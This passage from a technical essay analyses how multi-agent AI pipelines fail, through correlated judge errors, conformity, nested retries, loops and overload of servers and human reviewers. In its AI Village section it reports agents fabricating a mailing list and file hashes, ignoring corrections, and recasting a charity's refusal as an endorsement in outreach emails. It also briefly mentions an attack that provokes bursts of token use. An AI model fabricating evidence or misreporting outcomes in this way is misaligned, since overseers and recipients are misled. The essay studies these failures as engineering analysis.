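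The 89.3 per cent figure is also misleading on its own. The width of the confidence intervals suggests that Singh and Pawar divided the number of errors caught at each check by all 346 errors, including those the pipeline had already removed. Only about a quarter of the planted values were still in the text at the third check, so it may have caught up to 43 per cent of them. Errors in prose do look harder to catch, but the data do not show that nine in ten cannot be caught.

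A company that multiplies the miss rates of successive checks tends to overestimate its protection. Three checks that each catch half of all errors let through 12.5 per cent if their misses are independent, but 50 per cent if they all miss the same ones.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when the checker is another agent. Many systems ask several agents the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Reid and colleagues call it false consensus when agents agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. They say this can happen because similar models share errors or because agents conform to one another's answers.

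Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same errors on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

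When two agents are both wrong, comparing their answers would expose the problem in 40 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent. These figures understate the difficulty because they leave out how often the second agent is wrong when the first one is.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measure how often more recent models make the same error. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The three models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

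Suppose two judges each err in 8 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, the figure rises to 4.9 per cent, and when there are only two options, two wrong judges always agree. An answer on which they agree is then wrong about 5 per cent of the time, so the second judge removes about a third of the 8 per cent risk of relying on one. An independent second judge would remove about nine tenths of it, leaving a risk of under 1 per cent.

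Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for some of the joint errors. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, good judges will appear to err together on those items, which would explain about two fifths of the joint errors in the example.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

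Researchers summarise the loss as an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' three judges had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three leading judges from different companies. Its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for theirs.

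### Agents that adopt one another's answers

Conformity can lead agents to agree even when they start out divided. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. Four began with the right answer and three with the wrong one, all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds of reading one another's reasons, they settled on the wrong answer. One agent switched from the right answer at 0.63 confidence to the wrong one at 0.80. The agents had seen the same weak explanation several times but had found no new evidence.

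Discussion between models can do more harm than good. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), peers that agree on a wrong answer mislead a correct model more effectively than peers that agree on the right answer correct a mistaken one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform more to a wrong consensus when it comes from their own group. Earlier studies summarised in *CONCAT* (2026) found that larger models, and models with a confident first answer, resist peer pressure better.

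The two causes need different remedies. Agents cannot conform if they answer before seeing one another's replies, but they can still make the same error. Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors, though it does not prevent conformity.

### The mailing list that never existed

A well-documented case from 2025 comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents share a group chat and each has its own computer, email and memory. Four of them were planning an event for 100 people: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

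According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named as an export of the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. They ran for two hours a day, so the search took up to 32 agent-hours. They kept looking even after several people told them the list had never existed. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the helpdesk.

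According to the project's timeline, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files during the search, though a language model wrote the summary and it may contain mistakes. These hashes are identifying codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents, so none could have existed. To another agent, they would have looked like proof that o3 had the files.

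The agents' memories probably explain why correction failed. When the agents also came to believe they had lost sign-ups for the event, an organiser told them that one agent had probably hallucinated the loss and all of them had then recorded it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summaries of an agent's work can leave only the conclusion, which the next agent takes as given. The few chat messages correcting the agents contradicted four memories and a named file. Reid and colleagues class the episode as a drift in shared understanding because the agents held no vote, and note that using models from different companies did not prevent it. This single case with 2025 models illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

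### What reaches the last reader

A claim can even grow stronger while the evidence against it is still in an agent's memory. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later project in which agents emailed charities about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. When Heifer International declined to use it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had noted its own rejection in memory beside Sonnet's claim, but over dozens of emails it came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and in use around the world. Recipients of the later emails saw a definite endorsement from a named charity and no mention of the refusal.

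A report's coherence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In Singh and Pawar's study, a reader who judged by coherence alone would have preferred the less accurate reports. Reports from the pipeline with only a final check averaged 4.44 for internal consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, but just 20 per cent were free of planted errors. Reports from the pipeline with checks at every handoff averaged 3.93, and 68.6 per cent were free of planted errors. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower consistency score mainly to the gaps left where an agent had removed a wrong figure.

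The file on the burst pipe is just as coherent. Its four documents look like four separate confirmations to the insurer's approver, but only the intake agent read the form.

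## How retries and delegation multiply requests

The burst-pipe error did not add to the approver's workload. But if the policy database stops responding, the same pipeline can turn nine claims an hour into hundreds of requests, even though each agent works as designed. Requests can multiply when an agent splits a task among other agents, software retries a failed step, or agents keep sending work back to each other.

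### Splitting a task

Fan-out is the number of subtasks that one task creates. If every task creates *b* subtasks and this continues for *d* levels, the lowest level contains *b*ᵈ tasks. Suppose the assessment agent divides a flooded house among five sub-agents, one for each room. If each of them passes five damaged items to further sub-agents, there are 25 tasks, and if each item then needs five price searches, there are 125 searches. Increasing the fan-out from five to six at every level, a rise of 20 per cent, increases the number of searches by 73 per cent, to 216.

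Agents often choose *b* while they are running. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that creates sub-agents to search in parallel. Early versions created 50 sub-agents for simple queries, and some ran the same searches as others. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. At ten calls each, 50 sub-agents would have made 500 calls for a question that needed at most ten. A model usually follows such rules, but they are weaker than a limit in the software.

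Anthropic also measured tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted turns, the exchanges in which a model reasons and responds, instead of tokens. They compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations across six benchmarks.

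| Arrangement | Turns per task | Subtasks done by more than one agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Several agents that do not communicate | 11.4 | 48% | 37.0% |
| Several agents that message one another | 26.1 | 50% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator with other agents | 27.7 | 41% | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator, with messages between the other agents too | 44.3 | 46% | 45.2% |

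The extra turns barely improved success on average, although teams did much better on financial analysis and much worse on planning. Kim, Gu and colleagues also report an "overhead" of up to 515 per cent, which is the same measurement expressed as a percentage, since 44.3 turns is 515 per cent more than 7.2. They gave every system the same token budget, so teams had more exchanges, but shorter ones. The study is therefore more useful for estimating the number of requests than the cost.

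A fitted curve in which turns grow faster than the number of agents predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. The number of turns also depends on how the agents are arranged. With three agents, the average was 11.4 turns if they worked separately and 26.1 if they exchanged messages.

A team of agents does not always use more tokens than a single agent. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, though the two groups worked on different kinds of task. Average token use is also a weak basis for planning. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which token use varied by up to a factor of 30 between runs of the same task, and models' predictions of their own use were systematically too low.

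Sending several tool calls in one turn can save tokens, but it can also make bursts sharper because the tools receive the calls at the same moment. In *E-Bench* (2026), models that sent at least four tool calls per turn used an average of 0.44 million tokens per task, while two models that sent about two per turn used 1.18 million. The models differ in other ways too, but sending calls together avoids rereading the conversation between them.

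### Retries inside retries

Software repeats failed requests because many faults last only a moment. The number of requests multiplies when one layer of software with its own retries calls another. In the insurer's triage step, there could be four such layers:

1. The pipeline software starts the triage agent up to three times.
2. Each time, the agent's harness runs the policy lookup tool up to three times.
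3. Each time, the tool calls the database driver up to three times.
4. Each time, the driver sends the query up to three times.

If the database never answers, one claim sends it 3⁴, or 81, queries. At nine claims an hour, it receives 729 queries instead of the usual nine. The queries multiply because each layer waits for the layer below and starts again when that layer's last try fails. The four agents in the chain run in sequence, with the intake agent finishing before the triage agent starts, so three tries by each agent would add up to 12.

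Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives an example in which five layers multiply the normal load by 3⁵, or 243, which counts three attempts per layer in total. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* counts three retries after the first attempt, so three layers multiply the load by 4³, or 64. For the insurer's four layers, a limit of "three" could therefore mean 81 queries or 256, depending on whether it includes the first attempt.

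Agent frameworks make it easy to add another layer of retries. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool call up to three times, and LangChain also offers a retry component. A developer who switches one on may not know that the tool already retries failed requests.

The average is lower if some of the queries succeed. If each query fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number per claim is

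(1 − *p*⁸¹)/(1 − *p*)

This gives two queries when half of them fail, ten when nine in ten fail, and 56 when 99 in 100 fail, so the retry settings would look harmless in a test with only occasional failures. In a real overload, the failures are not independent, because retries add to the load that causes them. The overload can then outlast its cause. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server whose queue had not emptied ten minutes after a burst ended.

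Retrying also cannot fix a permanent fault. *ChromaFlow* (2026) gives the example of a missing file path, where another attempt takes time and money but gives the model no new information. Timeouts were more frequent in that study's run with extra recovery steps than in the run without them, although two runs are weak evidence.

### Loops with no limit

If the triage agent can return suspicious claims to the intake agent, one claim can go back and forth indefinitely, with the intake agent sending back 5 March each time and the triage agent rejecting it. The fan-out and retry examples have a maximum number of requests, but this exchange has no maximum unless someone sets one.

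In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops of this kind. Their program traced paths that could lead back to another model call, tool call or agent, and checked whether any limit covered the whole path. Manual review confirmed 68 faulty loops in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 25.0 per cent of them, repeated tool calls for 23.5 per cent, and conversations between agents for 20.6 per cent.

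In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. Other projects had a limit in the wrong place. A ten-turn limit on one agent does not cap the total number of turns if a second agent can reject the result and restart the first, because the count resets each time.

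The 47 projects are only 0.7 per cent of those examined, but the search covered only loops visible in the code, so it left out agents that make no progress because of what they write to each other. On the other hand, a loop without a limit may still end quickly in nearly every run, and Hou and colleagues did not measure how often these loops ran for a long time.

Evidence from running systems is more limited. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, Discord and a file system fell into long conversational loops and responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* summarises another test, which introduced faults such as timeouts and missing tools. Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2 per cent of trials, though some of those calls may have been reasonable. Attackers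 can also provoke such bursts. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this and measured 2 to 16 times the normal token use.

### Why fixed limits miss some of an agent's retries

An ordinary program retries failed requests by fixed rules. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a standard mode that sorts errors by type, waits longer after each failure, adds a random delay and stops when a quota runs out. The program sends the same request each time, so the repeats are easy to count.

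An agent may receive an error as text and plan a new step. Anthropic found that telling an agent a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked "surprisingly well". Unlike an ordinary retry, an agent can look for a missing fact in another source. But if that source depends on the same failing database, the new request is effectively a retry.

Suppose the harness allows three tries for each distinct request. The triage agent searches for a policy by number, then by the customer's name, then by address, using all three tries each time, for a total of nine queries. It repeats the searches with a claims-history tool that uses the same database, which makes 18. It then gives the task to a sub-agent, which starts with fresh counters and repeats all 18 queries. The database has now received 36 queries, though no counter has gone above three.

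The usual protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when a request is repeated so that the receiving system can ignore the repeat. This works only if the agent reuses the key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models that a tool call had timed out and gave them a valid key along with an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time.

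Choosing a suitable model may therefore solve this problem. Whether an agent retries at all is less predictable. When it was unclear what a status check could prove, Terra and the older GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if retrying was listed first. The four tasks were synthetic, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that either behaviour is better. Still, a small change to a prompt can alter the number of retries even if the operator leaves every retry setting the same.

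### A hundred agents retrying together

Retries do more harm when they arrive together. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes this in a test of a gateway, the software that passes agents' requests to companies that provide language models. Pandey and Singh work for a gateway company and used a simulated provider. When the provider returned a temporary error, all 100 agents failed at once, waited for the same fixed interval and retried together. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, so the rejected agents waited and retried together again. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was momentary.

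In their published reproduction, 100 agents switch at the same time to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Suppose the provider accepts the first 15 requests in each minute, and each agent retries every second until it succeeds. After the first wave, the remaining 85 agents send 85 rejected requests a second until the next minute begins. The last agent gets through after six minutes, when the group has sent 17,200 requests to complete 100.

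Better-timed retries would remove most of the 17,100 rejections but could not shorten the six minutes, because 100 requests need seven of the provider's one-minute allowances. Pandey and Singh recommend delays that grow after each failure and include a random element. In this case, most of the benefit must come from the longer delays, because the provider accepts only 15 requests per minute, however they are spread within it. Randomness helps more when a server could handle all the requests but not in the same second.

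Agents can also send requests at the same time when nothing has failed. The Amazon Builders' Library describes clients whose regular jobs all start in the first seconds of a minute or just after midnight. An insurer that holds overnight claims and releases them all at nine o'clock would create the same pattern.

### How technical faults become review work

Most of these extra requests never reach a person. The 81 database queries only read data, and the approver sees none of them. A technical fault creates review work when the repeated action sends something to a person, such as a new case, a request for permission or an escalation.

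Duplicate cases can arise when a submission succeeds but the confirmation is lost. The drafting agent sees a timeout, cannot tell whether the case reached the approver, and submits it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents on ambiguous failures like this one. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, especially when faults were frequent. If a third of the insurer's confirmations are lost and the agent resubmits each of those cases once, the approver receives 12 cases an hour instead of nine, and 12 is the most one person can examine.

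If the drafting agent rewrites the letter before resubmitting it, software that searches for identical records will miss the duplicate and keep both versions. The approver then has to work out whether the two letters concern the same claim, and may approve the same payment twice.

Approval requests can multiply even when nothing has broken, because the harness may treat a slow answer as a failed call. If an approver needs five minutes to review a case, but the harness waits two minutes for an answer and allows three tries, the second and third requests arrive while the approver is still reading the first.

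Fan-out also multiplies the requests sent to someone who approves individual actions. For a question that calls for a direct comparison, Anthropic's rules allow two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 tool calls each. If every call needed permission, one such question would produce 20 to 60 requests.

Faults reach people most directly through escalation, because agents are supposed to ask for help when they cannot continue. When the approver sees only exceptions, about 3 of the insurer's 9 claims an hour need attention. If the policy database fails, the triage agent cannot confirm anyone's cover, so all 9 become exceptions. If the assessment and drafting agents also escalate every claim because they lack the information they need, the approver receives 27 escalations an hour. Each is accurate, but all 27 come from the same fault, which the approver cannot fix.

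Requests that fail permanently can have the same result. If the 25 agents that never got through in the gateway test had each passed their task to the insurer's approver, a momentary error would have created more than two hours of work.

These routes follow from how the software operates, but researchers have mostly measured the effects on machines. Hou and colleagues list ticket creation among the actions agents can take and warn that a loop can repeat such outside effects. But they sorted the impact of their 68 loops into cost, blocked access to models, full context windows and exhausted rate limits, and did not count the tickets a person would have had to read.

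## How overload uses up computing capacity and money, and why it can persist

A working database could easily answer 729 queries an hour, the number that nested retries produced from the insurer's nine claims. A language model does far more computing for each request, so the same multiplication can exhaust it. A fault in an agent pipeline can use up five kinds of resource:

| Resource | What uses it up | First sign of trouble |
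|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Reading long prompts and writing answers | Slow answers, then timeouts |
| Model memory | The stored conversations of unfinished tasks | Slow answers, because the model has to process old text again |
| Rate limits | Calls or tokens per minute | Immediate rejections |
| Token budget | Every token the model reads or writes | Often none until the money has gone |
| Shared services, such as a database or code-hosting site | Queries, downloads and test runs | Errors in tools that other people also use |

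Which of these runs out first depends largely on who hosts the model. An insurer that pays a provider by the token will probably hit the rate limit first. The provider rejects requests above the limit, and the insurer keeps paying for those below it. An insurer that runs the model on its own machines has no rate limit unless it sets one. Under overload, memory fills up, the processors repeat work, answers slow down and calls time out. Retries can then spread the overload to the policy database.

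### How a loop runs up a bill

Suppose the intake and triage agents keep returning the burst-pipe claim to each other. Each exchange adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the software sends the model the whole conversation every time. After *n* exchanges, the number of tokens the model has read is

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, ten exchanges cost 11 cents, 100 cost about $10 and 1,000 cost about $1,000. If an exchange takes 30 seconds, a claim that starts looping when the office closes reaches 1,000 exchanges in a little over eight hours. By then the conversation would be a million tokens long, so it might fill the context window and end the loop sooner. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the bill, but ten times as many exchanges would still cost about 100 times as much.

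A spending cap limits the loss but can also cause an outage. If all the insurer's claims share one budget, a single claim stuck in a loop can use it up and halt processing of the rest.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

A queue normally empties once a burst is over. In a metastable failure, the overload continues after the event that triggered it has ended. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, introduced the idea using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. When retries are the cause, the failure develops in six steps:

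1. A trigger, such as a burst of requests or the loss of a server, upsets the balance between load and capacity.
2. Requests arrive faster than the system can handle them, and a queue forms.
3. The wait becomes longer than the clients' timeout.
4. Clients send their requests again, often while the system is still working on the originals.
5. The system spends more of its time on answers that nobody is waiting for, so its useful output falls.
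6. The trigger ends, but the repeated requests keep the queue long enough for new requests to time out too.

Bronson and colleagues, quoted on Brooker's blog (2021), call the feedback loop the root cause because many different triggers can lead to the same failure. An operator who fixes only one trigger remains exposed to the others.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why operators run systems that can fail in this way. A database that handles 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine in ten of them. This is efficient, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Bronson and colleagues call such a system vulnerable, meaning that it copes with its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload.

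Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. In December 2021, for example, a hidden software bug at Amazon Web Services caused a surge of requests, retries kept the overload going, and the outage lasted 9.3 hours. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, such as by dropping requests. The dated incidents run from 2011 to 2021, before companies deployed agents built on language models. They are evidence that self-sustaining overload causes serious outages in production, but they don't measure how often agents trigger it.

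### A server with little to spare

Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. When a burst raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, the server still had a queue at least ten minutes after the burst ended.

The server can spare only half a request a second, so if clients repeat more than one request in 19, arrivals exceed capacity. The probability that a new request will time out depends on *u*, the number of requests in the system. Alvaro and colleagues approximate it as

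*r*(*u*) = Σ (*μτ*)ⁱ e^(−*μτ*) / *i*!, summed from *i* = 1 to *u*

Here *μ* is the number of requests the server handles per second and *τ* is the timeout, so *μτ* is 90. The probability is close to zero with 50 requests in the system, about 6 per cent (more than one in 19) with 75, and about half with 90. Alvaro and colleagues found that the expected recovery time rises sharply at a queue length of around 75.

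Without retries, a queue of 100 would take about 200 seconds to clear. With retries, the queue in the model still empties eventually, as Alvaro and colleagues prove, but the wait can be far too long to be useful. After the spike, cutting arrivals to 8 a second, about 16 per cent below normal, brought a quick recovery.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that accounts based on overload describe the symptoms. They look for a loop of components that each work sensibly alone but destabilize one another, and call this a metastable fault. In their example, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, and the client software resends any unanswered request every four steps. The server works through its queue and the client resends requests to get answers, but the retries lengthen the queue, and the server wastes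 capacity on retries of requests it has already answered. After a long enough surge in requests, the backlog grows without limit.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires such a circle. But a system with one can still recover if it does its work in a better order. In the example, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each attempt or if the server handles original requests before retries. Putting original requests first may be hard with agents, because an agent's reworded retry looks like an original request.

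### Conversations that no longer fit in memory

Agents can cause a metastable failure without retrying anything. As a language model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token and uses them to produce later tokens. The server can store these in a key-value cache. An agent's next call usually repeats the conversation so far and adds the latest tool result. If the keys and values for the earlier conversation are still in the cache, the server only has to process the new part.

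Long sessions fill this cache because every call makes the conversation longer, and the server needs to keep the conversation cached while the agent waits for a tool. When the cache is full, the server discards the least recently used conversations. If an agent's conversation has been discarded, the agent must wait while the model processes it again from near the beginning. This makes the session last longer, and new sessions that arrive in the meantime compete for the same memory.

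Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, express this as a balance between arrivals and departures:

d*N*/d*t* = *λ* − *D*(*N*)

*N* is the number of unfinished sessions, *λ* is the rate at which new ones arrive, and *D*(*N*) is the rate at which sessions finish. At first, *D*(*N*) rises as *N* grows, but it falls once the sessions' conversations exceed the cache's capacity. If a surge pushes *N* so high that *D*(*N*) drops below the normal value of *λ*, *N* keeps growing after the surge ends.

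To test this on real hardware, Lu and colleagues replayed 216 recorded sessions of agents doing command-line tasks, with 7,108 model calls in all. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and 98 per cent of all prompt text repeated the previous call. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran on two H100 graphics processors, one for reading prompts and one for writing answers, under the serving software SGLang. An average of 3.3 sessions arrived each minute. The server recovered within 20 minutes from a ten-minute surge of 33 per cent, but not from one of 100 per cent:

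| | Without a surge | After the 100 per cent surge |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token of an answer | 0.2 seconds | About 60 seconds |
| Share of prompt text found in the cache | 95% | 27% |
| Useful output over the next hour | 138 sessions an hour | 17 sessions an hour |

Useful output fell by 88 per cent, but the server still completed 80 per cent as many calls as it did without the surge. Lu and colleagues count a session as useful only if it finishes within four times its duration on an idle server and its answers arrive at an acceptable pace. Much of the loss was therefore delay, which would amount to failure for an agent with a strict deadline.

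An operator might miss the danger because of the order of events. Before the surge, the server used only a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts. As conversations dropped out of the cache, rereading them pushed that use to nearly the maximum. Waiting requests then took up two thirds of the memory reserved for writing answers. This caused that memory to fill up too, even though the server was writing only half as many answers as usual.

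Lu and colleagues then tested whether the leftover sessions kept the failure going. They sent a burst of short sessions at four times the normal rate. When they ended all the burst sessions after ten minutes, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the burst sessions finish, the number of ordinary sessions kept growing and reached 2.4 times the number in a run without a burst.

A server may not recover even when load returns to normal. In simulations of a larger system, Lu and colleagues set normal load at half the rate that would overload the server permanently, then added a surge of 300 per cent. The server recovered in every run when arrivals then fell to a tenth of the overload rate, but in none when they fell to a fifth. Because a server with a useless cache finishes so few sessions, an operator might therefore have to turn away up to 80 per cent of normal traffic, compared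 with 16 per cent in Alvaro and colleagues' example.

Smaller surges can cause failure when the normal load is higher. Some simulated systems near their limit failed after surges of 25 to 50 per cent. In two production traces from Alibaba's model service, scaled down to one system, load in the busiest ten minutes was 16 to 49 per cent above the hourly average.

Slow tools make the problem worse because an agent's conversation must stay available while the agent waits. In one simulated system with tools 30 times slower, the cache was still the first resource to run out even after Lu and colleagues added ten times as much storage. A human checkpoint could have the same effect, though Lu and colleagues did not test this. The agents in the recordings typically waited 0.42 seconds between calls, while the insurer's approver needs five minutes for a case. If an agent has to continue after each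 approval, the server must either store its conversation during the wait or process it again afterward.

Their remedy, BASIN, admits new sessions only while their predicted conversations fit in memory, gives each session a fixed priority, borrows idle memory for the cache and rejects persistent excess demand. A simpler version running on four H200 processors delivered 2.35 to 3.59 times the useful output of a system that only extended the cache into ordinary memory, and 1.20 to 1.70 times that of the best competing method. Lu and colleagues evaluated the full version in simulation. When they switched it on after a server had already failed, clearing most of the backlog took 103 to 128 minutes.

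### Cancelled calls that come back

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested whether stopping work that nobody is waiting for can end a retry storm. The tests used vLLM, another program for serving language models, on one H100 GPU. The requests were artificial single calls with prompts of about 12,000 tokens, not agent sessions. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried within three seconds, up to three times.

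Calls arrived at 60 per cent of capacity, rose to 270 per cent for 107 seconds, and returned to 60 per cent for 12 minutes. The surge left a backlog that would take about 182 seconds to clear at full capacity, so calls at the back of the queue were certain to time out. For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhang and Wang measured how many of the calls made in those last 12 minutes eventually got an answer:

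| Clients retry | Server cancels abandoned calls | Later calls answered | Time until service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
| No | Yes | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| Yes | No | 0% | Not within 12 minutes |
| Yes | Yes | 13–15% | Not within 12 minutes |

With retries and no cancellation, the server completed work at 95 to 98 per cent of its capacity, but none of the later calls got an answer in time, a failure that a chart of processor use would not have shown.

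Cancellation freed the server from abandoned calls, but each cancelled call soon returned as a retry at the back of the queue. Calls waited about 120 seconds in the queue, so the retries that the server did start typically had less than half a second left before they timed out too. The server began processing the prompt, then the client gave up and retried again. In the runs Zhang and Wang traced, calls that the server later cancelled accounted for 79 to 85 per cent of the prompt tokens it processed. vLLM's counter missed between a third and a half of all prompt tokens processed, because it records a prompt only when the answer begins. An operator who relied on it would underestimate the load during an overload.

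This result differs from that of Lu and colleagues, who restored service in two minutes by ending sessions, because their sessions did not come back. If an operator cancels an agent's calls but leaves the agent running, the same requests may return within seconds.

Zhang and Wang found two ways to deal with the retries that were effective without cancellation. The first was a retry budget, which rejected retries once they exceeded 10 per cent of first attempts. Service recovered, but only 51 to 54 per cent of the calls made during the surge got an answer, about the same as with no control. The second, which they call coalescing, connected each retry to the work already under way for the same call. Every call from the surge onwards then got an answer, although nearly half of the calls made during the surge got theirs late.

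Coalescing failed when the server cancelled abandoned calls immediately, because retries then had no running call to join. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. The retries always arrived within that time, so the server never cancelled a call, and the test provides little evidence about clients that leave for good.

The danger also depends on the timeout. All three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered from a smaller surge that left a backlog of 54 seconds, well within the 120-second timeout. Longer timeouts would therefore let a server recover from larger surges, but they would also delay warnings of real faults.

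For the insurer, a late answer about a claim is usually better than none, which favours coalescing. But coalescing requires the server to recognise a retry as a repeat of an earlier call. The version of OpenAI's Python library that Zhang and Wang checked does not add an identifier for this by default, so the insurer's developers would have to add one.

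## Human review as a queue

The insurer's approver can fall behind much as a server can, but the insurer can't add trained approvers as quickly as it can rent machines. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long cases will wait. The basic calculation uses only the arrival rate, *λ*, and the service rate, *μ*. The approver receives 9 cases an hour and can examine 12, so the approver's utilisation, *λ*/*μ*, is 75 per cent.

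The simplest model, M/M/1, has one reviewer. It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones are rare. As long as *λ* is below *μ*, the mean time from a case's arrival to the decision is

1/(*μ* − *λ*)

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of undecided cases |
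|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

Going from 9 to 11 cases an hour raises the workload by 22 per cent and triples the mean time to a decision. In this model, one case in 20 takes at least three times the mean, so it takes at least an hour at 9 cases an hour and at least three hours at 11.

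The last column comes from Little's law, under which the average number of cases in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends there. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue is stable in the long run. A manager can also use it to estimate delays from a count of undecided cases. If an average of 27 cases are undecided and the approver decides 9 an hour, a case takes three hours on average.

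### A burst that takes a week to clear

Suppose a fault sends the approver 120 extra cases at once, while the usual 9 an hour keep arriving. The approver can examine 12 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 3 an hour and takes 40 hours, or a full working week, to clear. A case that arrives just after the burst waits about 10 hours if the approver takes cases in order of arrival.

Recovery time depends more on an approver's spare capacity than on their speed. The same approver would clear the burst in 20 hours if 6 new cases arrived each hour, but would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, if 11 arrived each hour.

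The calculation is similar when the extra cases arrive gradually. The duplicate-claims fault described earlier sends 18 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by six an hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour day. Even if someone repairs the fault that evening, the approver needs two more days to catch up.

### Work that comes back

So far, each case has needed only one review. In practice, the approver rejects some letters, the agents redo them, and the new versions return to the queue. Other cases come back because the approver missed a mistake and the customer complained. If a share *p* of reviewed cases returns each time, the approver's total arrival rate is

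*λ*/(1 − *p*)

If a quarter of reviewed cases return for another review, 9 new cases an hour become 9/0.75, or 12, reviews an hour, which is all the approver can handle. The queue then never settles at a steady length, although the number of customers hasn't changed.

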